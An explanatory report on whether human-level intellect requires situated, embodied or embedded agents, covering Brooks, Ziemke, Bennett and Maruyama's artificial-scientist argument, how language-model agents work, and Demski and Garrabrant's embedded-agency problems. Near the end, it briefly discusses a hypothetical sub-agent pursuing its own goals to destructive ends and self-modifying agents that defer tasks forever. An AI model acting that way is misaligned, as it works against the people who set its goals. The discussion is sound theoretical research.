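# Situated, embedded and embodied AI agents, and whether human-level intellect requires them

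## What situated, embedded and embodied mean, and how a language model differs

In artificial intelligence, a situated system senses and acts in an environment while that environment changes. An embodied system does so through a physical body. An embedded system is part of the world it reasons about. A language model, by contrast, starts out as a predictor of text. Researchers disagree about whether such a model could ever match human intellect, or whether only a system that acts in the world, perhaps with a body, could do so.

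Whether human-level intellect requires an agent to be situated, embedded and embodied depends partly on what counts as human-level intellect. Here it means the ability to do what a human scientist does, including choosing a question, planning and performing experiments, and learning from the results. This definition leaves open whether a body is needed. Another definition is performance across most of the tasks that people do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, used a loose version of it in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), where he described intelligence as "the sort of stuff that humans do, pretty much all the time". He thought most of daily life was routine activity in a changing world, with little problem-solving, so his definition comes close to requiring a body from the start.

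### The agent as a loop

An agent is a system that receives input from an environment and produces actions that affect its later input. A thermostat is a very simple agent. It measures the temperature and turns the furnace on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next.

An agent differs from an ordinary program in that its actions affect its later input. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that this definition makes every program an agent if all input counts as sensing and all output as acting. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and part of it, senses and acts over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what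 it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output normally makes no difference to its next input, and it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrected text as the writer typed might qualify. Agency also depends on the environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.

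Franklin and Graesser let a designer supply the agenda, so a thermostat meets their definition. Some philosophers require much more. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, hold that an autonomous agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms, and be the sustained source of its interactions with its environment. They conclude that language models fall short. One can accept that conclusion and still call a system an agent in the looser sense of the loop, which doesn't depend on where the system's goals come from.

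### Situated and embodied

Brooks called a robot situated when the here and now of the world, rather than an abstract description of it, directly influences its behaviour. He called it embodied when it has a body and its actions immediately affect its own sensations. His *New Approaches to Robotics* gives an example of each property without the other. An airline reservation system is situated but not embodied. Thousands of requests reach it every second, and each new booking can alter the answer it gives to the next customer, but messages are its only contact with the world. An industrial spray-painting robot is embodied but not situated. It has physical extent, and its control routines must correct for gravity and noise, but it does not perceive the shape of the object in front of it and just follows a pre-programmed series of movements.

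The airline example shows that a situated system's environment can be digital. Brooks also counted a program called Pengi among the new work. Agre and Chapman at MIT built it to play a video game that kept running while the program chose its moves. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, goes further and proposes operating systems and databases as real-world environments for research on complete agents, because experiments there take less money and effort than experiments with robots.

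"Embodied" is harder to define. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, found six notions in the literature. The loosest, structural coupling, requires only that a system and its surroundings can disturb each other's state, which covers almost anything. A granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra qualifies because the rock and the wind disturb each other, and software qualifies too. Historical embodiment also requires that the system adapted to its environment in the past, a condition that a program that organised itself could still meet. Physical embodiment requires a material body, which excludes software but includes the outcrop, chairs and tables.

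Ziemke's stricter grades of embodiment are based on living things. Organismoid embodiment means having a body that resembles an organism's in form or senses, even if only in one respect. For example, a small wheeled robot built to model how crickets locate sounds had two microphones set as far apart as a cricket's ears, and that spacing reduced the internal processing needed to respond to the right frequencies. Organismic embodiment is limited to living bodies, which produce and maintain their own parts. Social embodiment, the role of posture and expression in interactions between people, belongs on a different scale.

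Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to define "embodied" without including systems that are merely situated. Ziemke mentions a narrower version of physical embodiment that offers a workable solution. It requires a physical body with sensors and effectors through which the agent interacts with the world. Ziemke did not make it a separate category because it is difficult to say what distinguishes a sensor from any other channel of disturbance. Despite this difficulty, the narrower version excludes the outcrop. It also excludes the server on which a program runs, since the program does not use the server's casing and fans to sense or act on the world. An agent that controls a figure in a simulated world has "virtual embodiment", which is different from having a body.

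*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), a report on a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, notes that every intelligent system has a body and a location in a minimal sense, because it runs on physical material. The dispute is over whether the body and location contribute anything to the system's intelligence.

### Two meanings of "embedded"

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain what they mean by "embedded" with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. Emmy, the embedded agent, is part of the world she reasons about and is trying to change, with no clear boundary where input enters and output leaves. She is smaller than her world,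 so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can reason about herself and improve or damage herself.

Much of the theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. The best-known ideal is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so Demski and Garrabrant call it "dualistic" because the agent is made of more powerful stuff than its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the environment is also uncomputable, and the first AIXI therefore never considers the true environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) tries to define the embedded case directly, treating the environment as a computation that can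 simulate any algorithm and the agent as an algorithm simulated within it.

Cognitive scientists use "embedded" differently, for the thesis that thinking relies on structure in the surroundings. Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) illustrates this with a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. He can find her by scanning for signs of life and turning towards them. This takes much less effort than keeping a detailed inner picture of the room and searching it for a match to his memory of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes such strategies as off-loading mental work onto the environment. Extended cognition is the stronger thesis that outside props can be literal parts of the thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the difference with a car: the motor is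 part of what makes it a car, while the fuel only helps it run. Embedded cognition treats pen and paper like the fuel, as aids to thinking rather than parts of it.

The two meanings are independent. A person who multiplies large numbers on paper is an example of embedded cognition. If she multiplies them in her head in a dark room, she is still embedded in Demski and Garrabrant's sense, because her brain is a small part of the physical world. From here on, this report uses "embedded" alone in their sense and writes "embedded cognition" in full.

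### How a language model works

Developers train a text-only language model to predict text, and people use it without tools, sensors or lasting memory. Barandiaran and Almendros take GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as their standard case, and later models keep its basic design. GPT-3 first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. It turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers that give its position in a space where related words lie near one another. Engineers call this step "embedding", which is unrelated to either meaning above. The model then adds a signal that marks where the token falls in the passage.

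The resulting grid of numbers passes through 96 blocks in sequence. Each block has 96 "attention heads", which calculate in parallel how relevant the tokens in the passage are to one another, and a network that transforms the result. The model then assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one of the likely tokens at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the procedure on the longer text. It stops when it draws an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

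Training sets the parameters, the 175 billion adjustable numbers that govern these steps. They start random. Given "Elephants don't play", the untrained network might rate "purple" as the most likely next word, while the training text has "chess". An algorithm measures the gap between the network's probabilities and the right answer, works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce that error. GPT-3's developers repeated this over about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

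Later stages of training adjust the model to particular tasks and to people's ratings of its answers. In the rating stage, the model's own output affects how its parameters change, so training can include a little acting and feedback. The parameters stop changing when training ends, so the only record of a later conversation is its text, which the program feeds in again at each step.

Such a model resembles the AI programs that Brooks criticised in 1991, which received one problem after another to solve, with no outside world that had continuity, surprises or a history. Each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, which is a loop of a sort, but the loop contains only the model's own text. Conversation is harder to classify, because a user's next message depends on the model's last one, and if an airline reservation system is situated, then perhaps a chatbot is too. But a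 text-only model begins every conversation from the same state, which makes it more like Franklin and Graesser's payroll program than the reservation system, whose database carries changes over from one customer to the next.

### What tools, memory and feedback change

Few of the systems that people now use for serious work are text-only in this strict sense. Many also accept images and sound, which the program cuts into tokens too. The larger change comes from running the model in a loop with tools such as a terminal, a browser or laboratory software, which makes the system a language-model agent.

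Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. A controlling script gives the model the task and a description of the commands it may use. The model produces text containing a command, for instance to run the program's tests. The script executes the command on a real computer and adds the output, including any error messages, to the model's input. The model then produces another command, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the script reaches its limit. The network and its parameters are the same as before, but its input now includes information about an environment that its own output has altered and that other people and programs may also be altering. This is a situated agent by the same standard that makes the airline reservation system situated.

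Barandiaran and Almendros list other additions that developers combine with tools. The model can write out a plan before it starts, criticise its own output, or divide the work among several copies of itself. It can also store notes and summaries and read them later. They compare this to the way people use notebooks and to-do lists.

Feedback matters because uncorrected errors add up. If a job takes fifty steps, each with a 98 per cent chance of success, and the agent can never correct a mistake, the whole job will succeed only about 36 per cent of the time. An agent that reads the error message and tries again can do much better. In the debate about bodies and action, the contrast is therefore with the text-only model, and most current systems are not text-only models.

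### Six systems compared

| System | Situated? | Embodied? | Embedded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only language model | No. It continues a given text, and its parameters do not change with use. | No. It has no sensors or effectors. | Physically, yes: its computers belong to the world that its text describes. It takes no actions there, so the problems Emmy faces hardly arise. |
| Language-model agent in a terminal | Yes. Its commands change files and processes, and the results shape its next command. | No. It acts only through software. | Yes. It runs on computers that are part of the world it acts in, and it may be able to alter its own files and notes. |
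| Game-playing agent | Yes, if the game runs on while it chooses, as Pengi's did. | No. At most it has virtual embodiment. | Not in the game, which it plays from outside, like Alexei. Its hardware is part of the physical world, but it does not reason about that. |
| Robot that steers by its sensors | Yes. It responds to its surroundings as they change. | Yes. It has a body that senses and moves. | Yes. It is a small physical object among others and can damage itself. |
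| Automated laboratory | Only if results affect what it does next. With a fixed protocol it is like the spray-painting robot. | Yes. It has instruments that measure and machinery that handles samples. | Yes. Its equipment obeys the same physics and chemistry as its samples and can contaminate them. |
| AIXI, as an idealisation | In a thin sense. It exchanges actions and observations with an environment, but the two take turns. | No. It is a mathematical definition. | No. It is uncomputable and stands outside every environment it considers. |

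The entries for the laboratory and the game-playing agent depend on each system's design and on which environment is meant, so the labels describe a system in a setting more than a type of machine.

### Grounding, world models and interventions

Grounding is the connection between symbols and the things outside the symbol system that they stand for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad compared a purely symbolic mind to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He proposed that a learner start with its senses. It picks out the visual features that reliably distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded this way, "zebra" can get its meaning from a description, and someone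 who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Only a basic stock of words therefore needs direct contact with the world. It is not obvious that the problem carries over to language models, because they are neural networks, and Harnad aimed it at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, which he did not take to include neural networks. But a text-only model receives nothing except text, and its lists of numbers record how tokens relate to other tokens.

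A world model is an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including as a result of the agent's actions. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, had a very explicit one. It built a symbolic description of its rooms from camera images, and a planning program used that description to work out a sequence of actions. Pengi had a much slighter world model. It kept almost no record of its game but could predict what launching a projectile would do. Barandiaran and Almendros report the view that a model of enough text is, to that extent, a model of the world that the text describes.

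An intervention sets a variable by acting on it, whereas an observation only records the value it has. Suppose a chemist's records show higher yields from warm batches. Warmth may help the reaction, or the warm batches may all date from a summer when the laboratory had a different supplier. If the chemist heats one flask and leaves an identical one cold, the supplier can't explain a difference in yield, because the chemist chose which flask to heat. Small children do something similar when they handle objects and watch what happens. Millhouse and colleagues ask whether a neural network that learns passively from large data sets can realistically reach robust, general competence without intervening in this way.

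## Why a scientist is thought to need experiments and a place in the world

A chemist who heats one flask and leaves an identical one cold learns something about the effect of heating that she could not establish from old batch records. Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *The Artificial Scientist*, argue that a machine would have to perform experiments like this to count as a scientist. If they are right, a text-only language model cannot be a scientist, however much it has read, because experiments require a means of acting on the world.

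### A Nobel prize and a motto

Bennett and Maruyama took their target, the Artificial Scientist Test, from Goertzel's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey of research on machines with general intelligence and of the tests proposed for recognising one. An AI passes if it independently produces research good enough to win a Nobel prize. The prize is only a measure of quality here, since Scientific American reports that only living people, organisations and institutions can currently receive one. The test doesn't describe the abilities an AI would need to pass, and Bennett and Maruyama tried to work those out.

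Bennett and Maruyama began by defining a scientist as someone who establishes truth through experiment, not testimony. They drew this definition from the motto *nullius in verba*, which the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, adopted in its charter of 1662 and takes to mean "take nobody's word for it". Much of their argument and the main objections to it follow from this definition.

### From the motto to a list of abilities

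A system that doesn't rely on what others tell it has to infer what is true from what it observes. It therefore needs induction to get from observed cases to a general rule, deduction to work out what follows from what it already knows, and abduction to propose explanations that might be true. The chemist uses abduction when she guesses that warmth raises the yield. The system also needs a way to represent such hypotheses, but Bennett and Maruyama don't require a particular language.

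An experiment is supposed to identify cause and effect, so the system must reason about causes. It must also explain its results to people in terms they understand and care about. Bennett and Maruyama think that publishing the system's internal model would not be enough, because frontier research would produce models too complex for anyone to interpret. They therefore consider fluency in natural language desirable.

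Any set of observations allows far more hypotheses than a system with finite computing power can test, and facts alone do not determine which ones deserve attention. Bennett and Maruyama cite David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, and conclude that the designer must give the system a standard for choosing. They suggest judging a hypothesis by how plausible it is and by what anyone would gain from proving or disproving it.

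The system also has to weigh an experiment's benefits against the resources it uses. A good experiment isolates the suspected cause and holds everything else steady. An experiment that neither confirms nor refutes any single hypothesis may still be worth running if it helps the system choose better experiments later.

Some experiments are dangerous as well as expensive, and for these Bennett and Maruyama suggest that a geometric mean may be a better guide than an ordinary average. Suppose an experiment is equally likely to double a laboratory's resources or cut them to a fifth. The average outcome is 1.1 times the starting amount, a gain of 10 per cent. But each experiment starts with what the previous ones left, so one success and one failure together leave the laboratory with 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of what it had. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63 per experiment, so a laboratory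 that kept repeating the gamble would almost certainly ruin itself.

An agent that can use itself up or destroy itself this way is embedded in Demski and Garrabrant's sense. Alexei does not face this risk because he plays his game through a controller.

### Acting in the environment

The last requirement is a means of interacting with the environment. Bennett and Maruyama connect it to enactivism, the view that cognition arises through an organism's interaction with its surroundings. On this view cognition has four features, and they think experimenting obviously needs all of them. Cognition is embodied, because the experimenter needs something physical to act with, and embedded, because it works within the limits of a particular environment. It is enacted through what the experimenter does. It also extends into the environment, where the experimenter stores information and retrieves it later,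 as a chemist does with a notebook or a rack of labelled tubes. This last feature is the least secure, since the notebook may only aid the chemist's thinking rather than be part of it.

Bennett and Maruyama also stop short of endorsing embodied cognition in general, because "it is arguable that even a laptop has a body". They insist that experiments have physical requirements. A laptop that opened a valve through one cable and read a thermometer through another could meet those requirements for some experiments. With a sensor and an effector, it would have a body by the definition used here, but it would look nothing like a person or even a robot. The argument therefore does not support the idea that a scientist needs a humanlike body.

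### Adding or multiplying

An agent that can act does not have to wait for informative events to happen by chance. Bennett and Maruyama illustrate this with a task in which the agent receives two binary numbers and may either add or multiply them. For 10 (two) and 11 (three), the correct answers are 101 (five) and 110 (six). The agent isn't told that both operations are allowed. It is given only a list of examples, each showing one answer for one pair of numbers, and a fair coin decided whether that answer was the sum or the product.

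Suppose the list gives five for two and three, nine for three and three, and four for one and three. A program that looks for a single rule behind all the examples will fail, since neither addition nor multiplication fits every example. Bennett and Maruyama expect the Apperception Engine, a program based on the work of Richard Evans that explains sensory data by universal rules, to fail in this way. A more flexible learner could conclude that it should add two and three, multiply three and three, and add one and three. This reproduces the list, but it is only memorisation and doesn't help with a new pair, because the coin tosses follow no pattern.

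The better hypothesis is that both operations are always allowed, but the list fits the memorised hypothesis equally well. To tell them apart, the agent can take two and three again and answer six. If the answer counts as correct, the memorised rule for that pair is wrong, and the agent can try a few more pairs to see whether both operations work there too. If it counts as wrong, the choice of operation depends on the pair.

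A longer list of the same kind would not help, because each pair comes with only one answer. Even if pairs could recur, an observer might wait a long time. If the 65,536 ordered pairs of eight-digit binary numbers came up at random, a given pair would take 65,536 draws on average to reappear, and the first repeat of any pair would take about 320. Half of those repeats would show the same operation as before. An agent that chooses its own test can get the information in one step.

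A learner that allowed for randomness would do better than the two in the example. It could notice that about half the answers are sums and half are products, and guess that somebody was flipping a coin to choose between them. But it still could not tell whether the other answer would have been acceptable for any particular pair, which the experiment establishes.

However, the agent does not need a body for this experiment, because a program could do all of it by typing an answer and seeing whether it is right. The example therefore supports the claim that a scientist must be situated. Whether a scientist must also be embodied depends on what it studies, since testing what heat does to a flask requires something to heat the flask.

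### Later versions of the argument

Bennett and Maruyama (2021) concluded that an artificial scientist would need a combination of approaches to AI, because no single approach met all their requirements. Programs that manipulate explicit symbols were good at planning and produced readable hypotheses, neural networks were easy to connect to a robot's senses, and AIXI showed how to prefer plausible hypotheses. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) kept the scientist as the standard but dropped the prize. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments. Such a system needs motives of its own, and it must balance exploring to gain knowledge against acting to benefit from it. His formal theory of why software alone cannot be intelligent goes well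 beyond the 2021 argument.

Others have turned the idea into designs for research systems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) envisage an "autonomous generalist scientist" that combines AI agents with robots throughout a research project. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such a system would work, describing a loop of perception, language, action and discovery.

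Their example of improving a chemical reaction shows how the parts connect:

1. **Perception.** Instruments track the reaction over time, including any unwanted by-product. The system also receives information about the experiment itself, such as the state of the equipment and how far the procedure has got.
2. **Language.** A language model interprets these signals with the help of scientific literature, databases and chemical simulations. It might infer that the by-product comes from a competing reaction and propose an additive to block it.
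3. **Action.** The system turns this plan into laboratory operations, which a fixed robot arm, an arm on rails or a mobile robot carries out.
4. **Discovery.** If the by-product disappears, the system stores the explanation as well as the successful recipe, and uses it to choose later experiments. If the by-product remains, it revises the hypothesis.

The second and fourth steps distinguish this design from an automated laboratory that only searches for the best settings. Such a laboratory might change the temperature until the yield improved without investigating where the by-product came from. Zhuang and colleagues therefore set a demanding test for autonomous discovery. A system must complete several full cycles, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, with minimal human intervention, while keeping its work reproducible, traceable and safe. They propose this as a programme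 for future research and do not report a system that passes the test.

*Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) proposes a similar design with less emphasis on robots. Active inference is a theory, originally about brains, in which an agent acts partly to improve its model of the world. Duraisamy, an engineer at the University of Michigan, thinks current AI falls short in three ways. It lacks the concepts that scientists reason with, such as conservation laws. It finds correlations but struggles to work out what would happen if something were different. It also has too little contact with the experiments that decide whether a theory is true.

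Duraisamy argues that this contact is indispensable by citing Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Stephen Wolfram's claim that many natural processes can be predicted only by simulating every step. Neither gives that conclusion much support. Gödel's theorem is about what follows from a set of axioms, and an experiment does not normally supply the missing proof. Duraisamy's historical argument is better. Many theories were internally consistent but failed when tested, and Michael Faraday found electromagnetic induction by experiment before James Clerk Maxwell's equations existed to predict it.

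Duraisamy also makes two concessions that weaken the case for a fully autonomous, embodied scientist. He allows that a system could learn about interventions from a reliable causal model instead of the world, although somebody would first have to establish that the model was reliable. He also regards human judgement as a permanent part of the system, because a failed synthesis alone often doesn't show whether an instrument was badly calibrated, the model was wrong, or the compound cannot exist.

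In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Krenn and Champion (2026) place the difficulty in the aims and drives that Bennett and Maruyama left to the designer. Most of their ten questions for anyone who wants to build an artificial scientist concern these, including curiosity, surprise and interest. Some of these drives already have rough computational versions. Researchers have rewarded game-playing agents for taking actions whose consequences the agents could not yet predict, and such agents learned to play many games without using the score. This reward amounts to a simple rule for choosing experiments, and it works in virtual environments.

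Krenn and Champion mention the body only briefly in their essay, when they ask whether emotions such as wonder need a biological one, and they leave the question open. Their account of scientific understanding is deliberately neutral between humans and machines. They follow the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks in saying that a scientist understands a phenomenon when she can see what a theory implies for it without doing the exact calculation, a criterion that doesn't mention a laboratory.

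### Scientists do take people's word for things

The obvious objection to the motto is that no working scientist follows it. Paulson (2026), in *Nullius in verba*, writes that the motto looks "wildly hypocritical" at first, since modern science rests on a vast amount of earlier work and on equipment that few people will ever see. Even the early Royal Society gathered information by letter, and it appointed Robert Hooke to oversee experimental demonstrations for the other Fellows. So when Bennett and Maruyama write that an artificial scientist "must not rely on testimony", they ask more of a machine than anyone asks of a human scientist, who could not use journals under that rule.

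Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, draws a distinction between trust and reliance that makes a weaker version of the motto defensible. Trusting a colleague's report means assuming that she has good reasons for it, while relying on it means assuming only that she is capable of having good reasons and is trying to have them. Machery compares reliance to choosing a baseball line-up. Even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed, so a manager does not expect a particular player to hit the ball, but still has to put somebody in the line-up. In the same way, a scientist can act on a report while suspending judgement about whether it is well founded.

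Machery retells how a senior scientist discovered that a junior colleague had invented his data. His early results were exciting, and she had stopped reviewing his original records. She could have caught the problem by checking those records or having someone repeat the work. A text-only model can compare published reports for inconsistencies, but when the reports agree with one another and are wrong, it may have nothing else to check them against. The best reply to the objection is therefore that science can run largely on testimony, provided someone can check it against the world when it is in doubt.

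### Mathematics needs no laboratory

A mathematician can do work of the highest quality with only pen and paper. If an AI did the same, it would be odd to deny that it had human-level intellect just because it had never done a laboratory experiment.

One reply is that mathematicians experiment too, by trying out examples before they attempt a proof. An AI that does this with a computer is situated, since the results affect what it tries next, but it doesn't need a body. *Why it is important to build robots capable of doing science* (2002) gives a more radical reply. It describes science as grounded in the body's interaction with its environment and concludes that human bodies limit the theories humans can reach. It names mathematics as a prime candidate for study by robots with different senses. But even if bodies shaped the mathematics people invented, it wouldn't follow that a system needs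 a body to learn or extend it.

Duraisamy's design divides scientific claims into those that a computer can check as formal proofs and those that need simulations or experiments. Success with the first kind does not establish that a system can handle the second, because a proof can be valid even if its assumptions are false of the world. This suggests a narrower argument for the need for experiments, limited to empirical science. High intellectual achievement in mathematics still does not seem to require a body.

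### Letting people run the experiments

A system without a body could ask people to do its experiments, as human scientists often do. Peter Higgs shared the 2013 Nobel prize in physics for a theory he published in 1964, and thousands of other people built and ran the machines at CERN that detected the particle it predicted. So a scientist can win a Nobel prize without performing the decisive experiment.

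Krenn's research shows that machines can work this way too, at least in part. His programs have designed quantum physics experiments that no human physicist had found, and people have carried out many of them in laboratories. Humans also chose the questions here and did much of the interpretation. Understanding a new design usually took weeks, and after half a year of study Krenn and his colleagues still could not explain why some of the programs' gravitational-wave detectors should work so well.

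Zhuang and colleagues give the best reply, arguing that autonomous discovery breaks down if perception, reasoning or action is left to somebody outside the system. For example, a technician might find that the expected peak is missing from a chemical analysis and report that the reaction produced nothing. The compound may still have been there, since a signal can fade or disappear for reasons unrelated to the amount present. A system that receives only the technician's summary may abandon a correct hypothesis, whereas one with direct access could inspect the raw data, recalibrate the instrument, or measure again by another method.

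This argument is strong against delegating through brief summaries but weaker against delegation in general, because the technician could send the raw data and follow further instructions. The system could then steer the experiment through the technician, which makes it situated, although its interaction with the experiment would be slow.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "independently" in the Nobel test. Yin (2024) proposes a qualification test for AI scientists that requires the agent to finish without human help. This rules out delegation by definition, but Higgs would have failed by the same rule. Van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, holds that a person experiments by intervening on something and observing it to learn how it responds. She counts a scientist who uses a robot arm to do this as the experimenter. An AI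 that directs a technician for the same purpose seems to count as well, so long as it makes the scientific decisions.

Practical limits remain, and they depend on the experiment. In a crop trial that lasts a season, it hardly matters if instructions take a day to reach the field. Van Lier also describes AI systems for quantum computers that detect and correct errors in fragile quantum states while the experiment runs, though researchers had tested these systems only in simulation when she wrote. A human go-between would be far too slow for this, so the system needs a direct connection to the apparatus, but that connection can be entirely electronic.

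## The theory of agents that are part of their environment

An AI that runs a laboratory shares a power supply and physical laws with its instruments, so a badly planned experiment could shut them all down. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical accounts of what agents are and how they should reason, think every real agent is part of its environment in this way. They object that the standard theory of ideal agents describes an agent that acts on its world from outside.

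### How AIXI chooses an action

The best-developed theory of that kind is AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant write its rule for choosing the action at step k as follows, where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

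The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each q is a program that could be the environment, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum covers every program that would answer the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ.
- Each of these programs gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.
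- The square brackets add up the rewards from now until the last step.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. Each sum covers everything the environment might return after an action, and each maximum assumes that AIXI will then choose the best action available.
- The "arg max" at the front picks the action with the highest total.

AIXI needs no separate learning rule, because a program that would have produced a different past drops out of the last sum. Suppose two programs fit everything so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight of the longer, or 80 per cent of the total. If the shorter program predicts a reward only for pressing the left button, and the longer one predicts the same reward only for pressing the right, AIXI presses left. If no reward comes, only the longer program still fits, and AIXI presses right.

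*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average across environments with these weights. Other agents earn more reward in some environments, but none earns more on average. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is nearly true by definition. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 proof that for any agent that never randomises, including AIXI, there is an environment where it keeps falling well short of the best possible behaviour, however long it runs.

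AIXI stands outside its world because of the last sum. Computing it requires knowing which programs ever produce the required output, and no algorithm can decide that for every program, since some run forever without producing anything. AIXI is therefore uncomputable, but it considers only computable environments, so it has no hypothesis in which a machine inside the world computes its choices. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that AIXI could not predict, even in principle, that people were about to give it new sensors or more efficient code. They warn that an agent unaware that something could alter its memory or hardware may behave very riskily.

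Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that AIXI succeeds by being far larger than the world it learns about, so it never faces some of the problems that a real agent has to solve. They accept that uncomputability alone would be a weak objection, because many useful theories describe things nobody could build.

### Four features and four problems

AIXI gives a clear theory of agents like Alexei, the video-game player, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear one for Emmy, who lives inside her world. Emmy differs from Alexei in that her boundary with the world is blurred, she is small, she can examine and improve herself, and she is made of ordinary parts. These four features overlap, and so do the four problems they raise.

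Decision theory is the problem of what it means for Emmy to choose. Alexei can treat his game as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy's choice is another fact about her world, and she will make only one, so it is unclear what makes it better than the choices she didn't make. If the world also contains a copy of her, it is unclear whether she is deciding for one agent or two.

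Embedded world-models are a problem because Emmy is smaller than the world she has to model. Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules some out as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees assume "realizability", meaning that the true world is on the list, but Emmy can't store even one complete world. Without realizability, she can still predict almost as well as her best hypothesis. If she gave that hypothesis a prior probability of one in a thousand, her total error, measured in logarithms of probability, exceeds its error by at most the logarithm of a thousand. But she may switch between wrong hypotheses forever, and she may fail to identify what causes what. Her model can also change the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently.

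The problem of robust delegation arises when Emmy improves herself or builds a more capable successor, because she has to trust reasoning that she can't fully check. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant also worked, describes one way delegation can fail. Fallenstein and Soares studied self-modifying agents that treat their future selves as an ordinary part of the environment, and found that a naive agent of this kind could put off an important task forever. Roughly, each version leaves the task undone because it has proved that a later version will do it.

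Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against one another. If Emmy wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent that only tries to make money, the sub-agent might propose plans that make money by destroying the world. She could also create such a sub-agent by accident, since a search through enough possible solutions may turn up one that pursues its own goals.

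### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant's main example of the difficulty with choice is an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the ten. But suppose it knows its own program well enough to work out in advance what it will do. The usual way to evaluate an action A is to calculate how probable each result B is, given A:

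P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it won't take the five, the probability of A is zero, and so is the probability of B and A together. The formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent has no value for the five to compare with the value of the ten.

An agent that uses logical proof doesn't have to divide by anything, but it can still take 5 when it could take 10. Demski and Garrabrant show this with two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe program pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent program searches for a proof of any statement of the form "if the agent takes 5 it gets x, and if it takes 10 it gets y". If it finds a proof where x is greater than y, it takes 5. If it finds none after a long search, it takes 10.

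One would expect the search to find nothing. However, Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof.
2. Because 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes 5, and the universe pays 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
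3. The agent does not take 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it, so "if it takes 10 it gets 0" is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much, because steps 1 to 3 depend only on the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

The proof contains no error, so the agent can't correct its choice by thinking further. The claim about the ten dollars is true only because the agent doesn't take them, and the agent doesn't take them because it has proved the claim.

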